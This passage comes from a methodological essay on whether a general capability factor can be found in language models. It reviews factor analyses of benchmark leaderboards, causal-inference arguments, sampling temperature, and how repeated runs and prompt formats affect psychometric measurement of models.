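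Holland's worry applies almost literally when a developer trains a language model further, because new weights make a new individual. But overwriting an activation leaves the weights unchanged, and the model runs as it did before once the researcher stops, so the overwriting is a treatment in Holland's sense, applied to the same unit.

With language models, researchers can also come close to solving what Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the old one. With a light switch, we get around the problem by assuming that the room is the same each time we flick the switch. With two identical copies of a language model, a researcher can alter one and leave the other alone. (If the model picks its words at random, the comparison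 needs many runs, or the same random numbers in both copies.) This answers Holland's objection for the activations, but it doesn't yet show that any activation or combination of activations is the model's g.

### A language model whose score falls while it stays the same

Borsboom's two ways of changing John are easy to reproduce with language models. Suppose a leaderboard has a thousand models with an average accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Model A gets 70%, so its standardized capability score is 1. Over the next year, developers release another thousand models, which average 80% with the same spread. The average of all two thousand is now 70%, so model A's score has dropped to 0.

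In the last column of the table, no new models appear. A researcher instead alters model A so that it gets 60%.

| | At the start | After the stronger releases | After altering model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's accuracy | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Average accuracy of all models | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Model A's standardized score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of models below model A | 84% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who saw only the bottom two rows couldn't tell the releases from the alteration. "Model A has lost a standard deviation of capability" is true in both cases, but after the releases it is true only because the competition changed. Model A's weights and answers are the same as before.

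Claims about raw accuracy remain true after the releases. Model A still gets 70% of the items right and still beats an older model that gets 65%. But the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35 in standardized units, because the larger population is more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 14 points.

Claims about internal effects also remain true after the releases if they are about a model's answers. Suppose that disabling one attention head lowers model A's accuracy by six percentage points. The drop is the same before and after the releases, because nothing in the model's computation has changed. Expressed in standard deviations, though, the drop shrinks from 0.6 to 0.42. A researcher who reports only standard deviations could conclude that the head has become less important, when the only change is that other companies have released more models.

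An obvious fix is to keep scoring model A against the original thousand. Its score then stays at 1 whatever anyone releases, and only a change in model A's own answers can lower it. This rules out Borsboom's second way of carrying out the intervention, but it doesn't put g inside model A, because the anchored score still summarizes the model's answers. Similarly, Nibali's finishing time didn't depend on the other riders in the way his placing did, but it didn't make him fast.

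### What would count as evidence

If a researcher claimed to have lowered g inside model A, Weinberger's side would look for a drop in model A's raw scores across the test battery, by the amounts the factor model predicts. Ideally, model A would then perform on each test like other models at its new level of g. Nobody has shown this kind of exchangeability for people.

In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) derive a way to test the hypothesis that a treatment affects a set of test scores only through one latent variable, such as g. If so, the treatment's effect on each score, divided by that test's loading, must be the same for all the tests. With loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, a treatment that lowers the first score by 0.35 standard deviations must lower the second by 0.30. If the second score doesn't change, the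 treatment did not act only through g.

The same proportions must hold for any other variable related to the tests only through the latent variable. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used this requirement to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire that researchers often treat as measuring one thing. If overall life satisfaction were what mattered for survival, the answers of people who later died should differ from those of survivors on each item in proportion to that item's loading. The data gave strong evidence against this. So items can appear to share one common factor and still fail this test when researchers treat that factor as a cause.

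Their result is about group averages. To apply it to model A alone, a researcher has to assume that loadings estimated from differences between models also hold within model A, which is part of what Weinberger and Borsboom are arguing about. The researcher has to look at the raw answers, because proportional changes in standardized scores can't settle the argument. The release of stronger models can also produce such changes, as it did with John's 0.7.

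Even a proportional fall in raw scores could have another explanation. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, give the example of drinking a lot of alcohol, which might lower a person's intelligence or might affect the test answers directly. These two effects are hard to tell apart because intelligence is visible only through the answers. An alteration that garbled some of model A's output would lower its scores on every test without affecting its reasoning. The researcher would need evidence other than the scores to know what the altered component does.

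Van Bork and colleagues still favour a causal interpretation of the factor when the purpose is to measure something. If we instead treat the factor as a summary of the variance that the tests share, it is part of the scores and so can't cause them.

Borsboom could accept a successful alteration as evidence that g acts within model A. In the 2003 article, he and his colleagues had already said that conclusions about causes within individuals require a model that explicitly represents processes at that level. He and Weinberger would disagree about what to conclude if researchers altered every component they could find, in every model on the leaderboard, and each alteration lowered scores on only one or two tests. If that search were exhaustive, Weinberger would have to conclude that g does not cause the scores at all, while Borsboom could still say that it causes the differences between models.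 A failure in model A alone would not commit Weinberger to that conclusion, because the principle that a population-level cause must act in some subpopulation requires only that g act in at least one model.

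## What factor models fitted across language models show

To factor-analyse a table of language models' benchmark scores, the analyst correlates every pair of benchmarks across the models and puts the results in a matrix. The rest of the analysis uses only this matrix, not the scores of individual models.

Researchers next look for a few factors that could have produced the correlations. To decide how many, they often use parallel analysis, which compares the real correlation matrix with matrices made from random numbers and keeps only the factors stronger than chance would produce. They then name each factor after the benchmarks that load on it most heavily.

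Researchers often sum up the result as the share of the variance that the first factor, or the first principal component, accounts for. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component's share is

r + (1 − r) / K

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component explains 55% of the total variance. At the same correlation, this share is higher when there are fewer benchmarks. Even with four completely unrelated benchmarks, it is 25%. A factor model usually gives a lower figure because it excludes the variance specific to each benchmark.

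### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first published analysis of this kind. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The factors were comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning; and language modelling in the narrow sense of predicting the next word in ordinary texts. The three-factor model fit poorly, with a score of 0.70 on the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. Psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The poor fit is not surprising, since the analysis involved estimating more than 100 quantities from 29 language models, 21 of which came from three companies.

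Burnell and colleagues also found that instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. They took this as a sign that changing a model in a way that improves one ability might impair another. But that claim is about the effect of changing a single model, and the correlations compare models that also differ in maker, size and date. The sample allowed a closer comparison, because it included four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each.

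Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. They expected to find four abilities taken from research on human intelligence, with a general factor above them. That structure failed because it produced negative variance estimates, which are impossible. A single factor fitted poorly. A third structure fitted well, with a general factor on which all 12 tests load, a narrower factor for reading and knowledge, and three extra links between similar tests. However, they chose it after seeing the data, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

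The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. Ilić and Gignac attribute part of the difference to the benchmarks. Many have hundreds of questions, so their scores contain little random error. The benchmarks are also more alike than the parts of a full intelligence test, since none tests spatial ability. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share "a common underlying efficiency in processing information". This is an individual-level claim, which a factor in the differences between models can't establish.

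More recent analyses also find one strong factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. They also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning, were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but a general factor is general only across the kinds of tests used to fit it.

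Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 major model releases from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance among those 19 models.

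| Analysis | Language models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66%, plus a narrower factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |

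These percentages are on different scales. Krakauer's figure includes variance specific to each benchmark and comes from only five benchmarks. Kearns's figure is a share of only the variance that the five factors together explain.

### An unusual population

Kearns doubts that language models form the kind of population that statistical inference normally assumes.

Many of the models are closely related, like the two variants of Mistral 7B, because developers often train an existing model a little further or merge two into one. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded 85% of them, mostly because they were too similar to others, judged partly by their names. Two less strict selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave much the same results, so near-copies probably did not create their general factor. Removing near-copies still leaves models from the same family. *A Latent Variable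 Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by including differences between families in its statistical model.

As Krakauer points out, nearly all developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, which could make benchmark scores correlate without any shared mechanism. Developers also work to improve their scores, and a company that prepares its models for one popular benchmark will probably prepare them for the others.

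Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. This can distort the correlations between benchmark scores as well as the averages. For example, if a company releases a model only when its average on two benchmarks is high enough, any released model that is weak on one benchmark must be strong on the other, which lowers the correlation between them.

The set of available models also changes quickly. Three months after Ilić and Gignac downloaded their data, 264 of the models had disappeared from the site. Hugging Face closed the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of Kearns's data, in March 2025 because its benchmarks no longer tested what newer models could do.

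### How the factor depends on the sample

The choice of models can greatly affect the results. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and half are new. Within each generation, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The new models score 20 points higher on average on every benchmark. In the combined sample, each benchmark's scores have a variance of 125, of which 25 comes from variation within the generations and 100 from the gap between them. The covariance between any two benchmarks is 100, so they correlate at 0.8. With five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 84% of the variance, even though neither generation has a general factor.

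Release date contributes to the 90% of variance that Krakauer's first component accounts for. Date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on the five benchmarks. But when Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. Models that score above the trend for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

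Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models have become more specialized since developers began releasing ones trained to reason at length before answering. The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models, and chance produces strong correlations in such a small sample. Four models tested on four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, and three models would give more than 70%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few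 to confirm a change in structure. The fall from 92% to 80% is somewhat better supported because it is based on eight and seven models.

When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, the first component never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. The two results are compatible because the combined sample includes the large differences between early and late models, most of which are missing within each period. The same scores can therefore show a general factor that is weakening or one that is as strong as ever, depending on which models the analyst groups together.

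A single model makes less difference. DeepSeek V3 had the most influence, and adding it rotated the first component of the five-benchmark analysis by 6.4 degrees. The old and new sets of weights still have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. In these data, the sample of models affects the factor's strength much more than it affects which benchmarks contribute to it.

Krakauer removes the first component, correlates what is left of the benchmark scores, and takes the result as further evidence of specialization. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24, but most of this negative correlation follows arithmetically from removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to almost zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation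 of exactly −0.25.

After the general factor is removed, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so there may be narrower abilities beneath the general factor. But these correlations also depend on the sample. Between the second period and the third, the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13.

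### Size as a stand-in for ability

Kearns argues that earlier analyses found a general factor largely because they left out model size. Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. When Kearns fitted a curve relating each task's scores to model size and correlated the residuals, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for part of the correlation between tasks, but much of it remains.

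Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, separates size from ability by putting size one step earlier. In simplified notation, the position of language model j on capability k is

c_jk = w_k log(n_j) + u_jk

where n_j is its number of parameters, w_k measures how much size contributes to that capability, and u_jk is whatever size does not explain. The capabilities then determine the score on each task, with some error:

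score_ij = Σ_k L_ik c_jk + e_ij

Here L_ik is the loading of task i on capability k. Models of the same size can therefore differ in capability, and models with the same capabilities can score differently on a task because of quirks in its wording or format.

Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. The new scale corrects for guessing and stretches the top end, so on a task with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than twice as much as one from 50% to 55%.

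Using ordinary scores and no information about model size, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Size predicted about 47% of the variation in models' positions on that factor. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

Another of Kearns's results undermines that conclusion. A version with stretched scores and no size term gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). So the dominant factor split when Kearns changed the scale, and adding size made hardly any further difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so finding several of them does not rule out a general factor above them. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalize complexity, but other measures of fit got slightly worse.

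The evidence that scale matters to the general factor is stronger than the evidence that it explains all of it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor, and most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, because two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses compute, the total calculation used in training, and finds that the first principal component of leaderboard scores clearly rises with compute while the second and third stay almost flat.

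In Kearns's equations, capability depends on model size and scores depend on capability. As Kearns acknowledges, the equations do not show that these relationships are causal. Kearns suggests that researchers could test causal claims by intervening on the parts of a network linked to a capability.

### A general factor without a general ability

Even if we could measure scale perfectly and a strong general factor remained, it would not follow that the models have a general ability. Psychologists have known for more than a century that other arrangements produce the same correlations, and Krakauer mentions two.

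The first comes from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent processes. Tests correlate because their samples overlap. Imagine 1,000 processes that vary in quality from one examinee to the next, with no connection between the quality of one and that of another. One test uses 490 of them at random, and a second test uses 360. On average they share about 176. If every process contributes equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

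176.4 / √(490 × 360) = 0.42

A one-factor model with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 implies exactly the same correlation. The two models agree because, when tests sample processes at random, the expected correlation between any two tests is the product of two numbers, one for each test, as it is in a one-factor model. Each number is the square root of the proportion of processes that the test uses. In this case, a high loading means only that a test uses more of the processes, and nothing in any examinee corresponds to the general factor.

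Thomson's theory seems at least as natural for a language model as for a person, because a network contains thousands of attention heads and neurons, and a task may depend on many of them. Different models could also use different components for the same task, which would be local heterogeneity. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a modular organization inside each model. Researchers can look for this organization by disabling parts of the model.

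The second arrangement is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated but help one another to grow. A child with a good memory picks up words more easily, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. For two abilities, the end result of such growth is

x₁ = c₁ + m x₂
x₂ = c₂ + m x₁

where c₁ and c₂ are what each ability would reach alone and m is the strength of the help. If c₁ and c₂ are unrelated and equally variable, the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). With m = 0.25 this is 0.47, about the average correlation between mental tests in people. When many abilities help one another in this way, a factor analysis of the results finds a general factor.

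In a language model, this help between abilities would have to occur during training. For instance, learning to read complicated sentences might make it easier to learn from arithmetic word problems. Unlike Thomson's theory, mutualism says that abilities affect one another within an individual. It doesn't include a general ability among the causes.

Scale and shared data are a third possible explanation for the correlations between benchmarks. If scores on two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with a developer's training budget and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.49. The common cause in this case is the budget. A larger budget might produce a single mechanism that helps with every task or thousands of separate improvements. A correlation matrix cannot distinguish these possibilities, and testing more models would only make the estimate of that matrix more precise.

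### Causal arrows from leaderboard scores

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) make stronger assumptions to look for causal relationships among the latent capabilities themselves. Their paper, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, uses the scores of more than 1,500 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Jin and colleagues worry mainly about confounding by the base model, the model that other developers fine-tune to make their own versions. A strong base tends to raise all its descendants' scores. If models that follow instructions well are also good at mathematics, this may only be because they started from a better base. The researchers therefore compare models that share a base. Their main analysis covers the descendants of four base models, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Alibaba's Qwen.

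The method assumes that, among the descendants of each base model, capabilities affect one another linearly, with strengths that can differ from base to base. It also assumes that benchmark scores depend linearly on capabilities, in the same way for every base. Within each group of descendants, the method first separates the scores into statistically independent sources, much as a computer can separate the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones. It then searches for a single set of capabilities that fits all the groups. Differences between the bases make this possible by narrowing down which sets could fit every group.

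Jin and colleagues arrive at three capabilities in a chain. The first tracks general reasoning and knowledge, the second instruction following and the third advanced mathematics. For the third, the model is

z₃ = w₁₃ z₁ + w₂₃ z₂ + ε₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are a language model's positions on the capabilities and ε₃ stands for everything else that affects its mathematics. The arrow from instruction following to mathematics means that if someone raised z₂ by one unit while keeping z₁ fixed, z₃ would rise by w₂₃. Raising z₃ would leave z₂ where it was.

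This reading requires the "everything else" terms to be independent of one another, which holding the base fixed does not ensure. A careful developer might fine-tune a model on good examples of both instruction following and mathematics, while a careless one uses poor examples of both. The two capabilities would then be correlated among models with the same base, even if neither affected the other. Jin and colleagues assume that there is no such shared influence.

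The chain also depends partly on which base models they include. When they added two smaller ones, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the other two stayed much the same. They therefore consider the link from instruction following to mathematics more robust than the one from general reasoning to instruction following.

They tested the more robust link directly. They fine-tuned three of the base models on roughly 500 examples of instruction following, and scores on difficult mathematics problems improved. This is better evidence than the leaderboard correlations because they made the change themselves. But fine-tuning can change many things in a network at once, so better instruction following may not have caused the gain. Even if it did, the models might not have become better at mathematics. Jin and colleagues suggest that some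 gains of this sort come from following the instructions better. For example, a model might already have been finding the right answer but writing it in a form that the marking program rejected.

The arrows describe what happens when developers fine-tune one base model into different models. Within a single model instance, all three capabilities are constants, like John's intelligence in Borsboom's account. An arrow from instruction following to mathematics does not mean that one part of Qwen processes the instructions and passes its result to another part that does the algebra. The network might work that way, but the leaderboard scores could be the same if it didn't.

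## Repeated answers from one model with fixed weights

Nobody can ask a person the same question a hundred times under the same conditions, because the person would remember earlier answers, get tired or work out the trick. In their 1968 textbook on mental testing, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick dealt with this problem by borrowing a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A researcher asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases the effects of being asked, and asks him again. Mr. Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so his answer varies. After many rounds, the proportion of favourable answers gives his probability of answering favourably.

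Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain why Lord and Novick needed a thought experiment to define a person's true score. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and it defines the true score as the average over repeated measurements. The idea comes from astronomy, where repeated observations can reasonably count as independent. People change between measurements, so Lord and Novick imagined a Mr. Brown who doesn't. The thought experiment only gives the probabilities in test theory a meaning when they refer to one person, and it doesn't support or refute any theory of the mind.

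### Wiping the memory of a language model

When a language model's weights are fixed, earlier questions can affect an answer only if the program includes them in the text that the model processes. A new conversation therefore starts from the same state as the last one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that researchers can draw independent answers from a model, whereas humans cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 models on competition mathematics, sending each question separately so that no model had access to earlier ones.

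The answers vary because the program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities for the next token. The same text and the same weights give the same probabilities, so wiping the memory doesn't produce any variation by itself. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature t, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1.

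Suppose a model answers an item with a single token and gives the right token a probability of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.30. At temperature 1, it gets the item right 70% of the time. At 0.3, it is right 94% of the time, and at 0 it is always right, because the program always picks the more probable token. If the probabilities were swapped, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would reduce the success rate from 30% to 6%.

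A response probability belongs to a model instance under stated conditions, including the exact prompt and the temperature. *TEL'M* (2024), a guide to testing language models, recommends recording whether the tester can clear the context and whether the developer is still training the model, since a model with new weights is a new individual.

When the answer is a single token, a researcher may not need to repeat the question, because some models' token probabilities are available directly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared the two methods for seven models and found that averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 with the averages implied by the token probabilities. When the answer is a long piece of reasoning or a computer program, there are too many possible texts to sum over, so the researcher has to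 sample.

The temperature also determines which reading of John's 0.70 applies. At temperature 1, the model in the example is a stochastic subject with its own 70% chance of answering correctly. At temperature 0, each model should always get a given item right or always get it wrong, so a probability of 0.70 can only describe a group of models, as in the repeated sampling reading.

Real results on capability tests often fall closer to the second case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts, usually at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so most of the probabilities of passing were evidently near 0 or 1. A model could still fail a later run on a problem it had always passed, since a model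 with a 90% chance of passing each run would pass five in a row 59% of the time.

Temperature 0 does not always remove the variation in practice. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of prompting one OpenAI model at different temperatures, and the scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. By contrast, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used a deterministic scoring procedure in which rerunning a prompt gave identical answers. The results probably differ because of how the models were run. Companies that provide models over the internet seldom guarantee identical computation, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the answer may differ too.

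### Why separate answers do not covary

Borkenau and Ostendorf collected many rounds of answers from each of their students and looked for factors in each student's answers. This method can't work for a single model if its weights are fixed and each round is a separate conversation.

Model A gets one item right with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The random choices in the two conversations are independent, so the probability of getting both right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The covariance is the probability of getting both right minus the product of the two separate probabilities, so it is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. Model B, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, also has a covariance of zero. The last row of the table combines equal numbers of runs from each model.

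| | Item 1 correct | Item 2 correct | Both correct | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The pooled covariance is 0.46 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.04, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. This covariance comes entirely from the difference between the models. A correct answer to item 1 makes it more likely that the run came from model A, and therefore that the answer to item 2 is also correct. If we already know which model produced the run, knowing whether the first answer is correct doesn't help us predict whether the second is.

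If a researcher asks each item a hundred times in separate conversations, answers from the same "run" have no special connection. The 17th answer to item 1 is no more connected to item 2's 17th answer than to its 60th. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, the run number was only a label on a request, so shuffling the labels within each item would lose no information.

More repetitions make the difference between A and B clearer, but they don't help to find a factor within model A. If the researcher averages ten answers per item before correlating, the pooled correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.68, and with a hundred answers it reaches 0.96. The covariance within each model is still zero, apart from chance fluctuations in the sample.

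The result depends on the answers being independent. Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider could break this condition by storing and reusing earlier answers, or by gradually changing how it runs a model. Asking both items in one conversation could also break it, because the model would keep the memory of the first item that the procedure is supposed to erase, and an error on that item might affect the second.

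In Borsboom's terms, any latent variable that explains the differences between models is locally irrelevant to these repeated answers. This tells us very little about a language model, because we know before collecting any data that no factor will appear. If no factor appeared in a person's daily extraversion answers, we would learn something about how stable the trait is.

The absence of a factor is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general ability. Suppose both items depend on the same attention head, and disabling it would lower both of model A's probabilities to 0.2. While the head is intact, it is equally available in every run, so it can't make the two answers covary across runs. The covariance would also be zero if the items depended on entirely separate parts of the network.

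Researchers can still use repeated answers to test part of local homogeneity, which they can't check directly in people. If an item response curve gives models at a certain ability level a 70% chance of answering an item correctly, researchers can check whether each of those models gets it right about 70% of the time.

Single answers are not enough for this check. Luo and colleagues compare two models from the table of 1,348, Phi and DeepSeek, which have similar overall accuracy. Exactly one of them was right on 2,158 of the 5,761 items, or 37%. But two identical models, each with a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, would disagree on 42% of items by chance. Scores on whole tasks are more informative because they average over many items. Phi scored 39.2% on Object Counting and DeepSeek scored 61.2%, so a curve that depends only on overall ability is unlikely to give the right probabilities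 for both.

### Separating models, items and repetitions

Researchers can't tell whether a difference between two models on an item is stable or an accident of one run unless each model answers the item more than once. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes this problem in tests of AI agents, where runs are rarely repeated with the same model, task and supporting software.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected enough repetitions to separate the two. They asked ten models to rate about 107,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally good each word is. Each model rated every word five times on each scale at temperature 1, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they fitted the model

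y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

where y_ijk is the rating of word i by model j in repetition k, and μ is the overall average. The term τ_i is how far the models together rate the word above or below that average. The term β_j is model j's tendency to give high or low ratings in general, and ι_ij is its stable deviation on that particular word. Whatever changes from one repetition to the next goes into ε_ijk.

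On average, differences between words accounted for 32.1% of the variance in ratings, and the models' stable deviations on particular words accounted for 16.9%. The rest came from general rating tendencies and variation between repetitions. The share from stable deviations ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with a gender. In simulated data without such deviations, this share stayed below 0.04%.

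These deviations also had some structure within each model, since a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models. This doesn't contradict the independence result, because the covariance here is across words rather than repetitions. The words in effect take the place of examinees. The finding describes how one model's ratings are related to each other, but not what in the network produces them.

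Contreras used repetition to check a factor model. He gave 25 models 300 statements and scenarios about their own behaviour, such as whether they add unnecessary disclaimers, and repeated each item 30 times, always in a new conversation. A factor analysis of 240 of the items found five factors, including verbosity and guardedness. Contreras then averaged each model's answers to each item and repeated the analysis on the table of 25 models by 240 items. The new factors matched the old ones with a similarity of at least 0.99.

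We should expect this close match if the repeated answers are independent. Variation between runs adds noise to each item but no covariance between items, so averaging over runs leaves the same factors. All five factors describe differences between the 25 models.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) finds that averages are much more stable than single answers. Fifty models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and their two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases. For 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.915.

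All three studies measure dispositions, meaning how models rate words or describe themselves, rather than capabilities. A stable self-description may also be inaccurate. In Contreras's study, the correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behavior averaged only 0.09.

The closest equivalent for capabilities comes from Potatmitis and colleagues, who ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, including programming, science problems and writing sonnets. About 73% of the variance came from identifiable factors, mainly item difficulty and the fact that different models did well on different tasks and items. Much of the unexplained 27% is probably randomness in single answers, since they had already accounted for each model's stable performance on each item.

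Only 0.6% of the variance came from some runs scoring higher than others across a whole task. Even that could be mostly chance, because the randomness in individual answers doesn't fully average out over a run. With 50 items per task, for example, a 27% share of random variance would alone produce about 0.5%. The result fits well with separate answers being independent.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for the median model, differences between the programming problems accounted for 74% of the variance in single-run results. If the aim is to generalize to new problems, rerunning the model on the same problems indefinitely could therefore narrow the uncertainty about its overall score by only 14%.

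Averaging repeated answers helps more when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. Wang finds that randomness in the answers usually becomes the larger source of error in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest gap that a researcher could reliably detect between two typical models fell from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 when the analysis paired their results by question and averaged repeated answers. Factor analysis across models relies on differences between models, so it benefits from the same averaging. However, these capability studies only measure how much each source contributes to the variance, and don't test whether a general factor still appears when researchers refit the factor model to averaged answers.

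### Changing the conditions for every item at once

Covariance within a model appears when something varies from run to run and affects many items together. Suppose a researcher gives model A a clear prompt in half of the runs and a confusing one in the other half. Its probabilities of answering the two items correctly are 0.9 and 0.8 with the clear prompt, and 0.6 and 0.5 with the confusing one. The answers are independent under either prompt, but across all the runs they have a covariance of 0.0225 and a correlation of about 0.11. With enough items, a factor analysis would recover the prompt as a factor that fully explains this correlation.

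*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) demonstrates the effect for dispositions by giving each model a range of personas. The models reported their attitude to honesty in one session and did an honesty task in another. Across personas within a model, the reported attitude predicted behaviour with a standardized effect of 0.30, compared with −0.09 between models. The link within a model held across sessions because both sessions used the same persona. This result shows that the persona affects both the attitude and the behaviour, but not that the attitude causes the behaviour.

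The format of a prompt can have large effects on capability test results. Li and Ni tested models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, using 16 combinations of instructions and answer orders. A small Llama model beat a small Qwen model by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt had no examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when two solved examples came before every question.

The Llama model's drop in science performance disappeared when Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns in a chat, so the model had not lost any scientific knowledge. The format had changed how well the model expressed its capability, and a factor based on runs with different formats would mostly reflect that effect.

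Even the relative difficulty of the items depended on the prompt. For every model, at most 65% of the variation in item difficulty under one combination of wording and answer order was stable across combinations. A researcher could therefore measure a model's response probabilities precisely with one prompt and still be badly wrong about its response probabilities with another.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Repeated answers in the same language were highly consistent, but switching languages raised some of a model's scores and lowered others. These questionnaires measure dispositions rather than capabilities. On a capability test, a language effect could also reflect differences in several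 things, such as understanding the question, knowing the subject and writing the answer in the required form.

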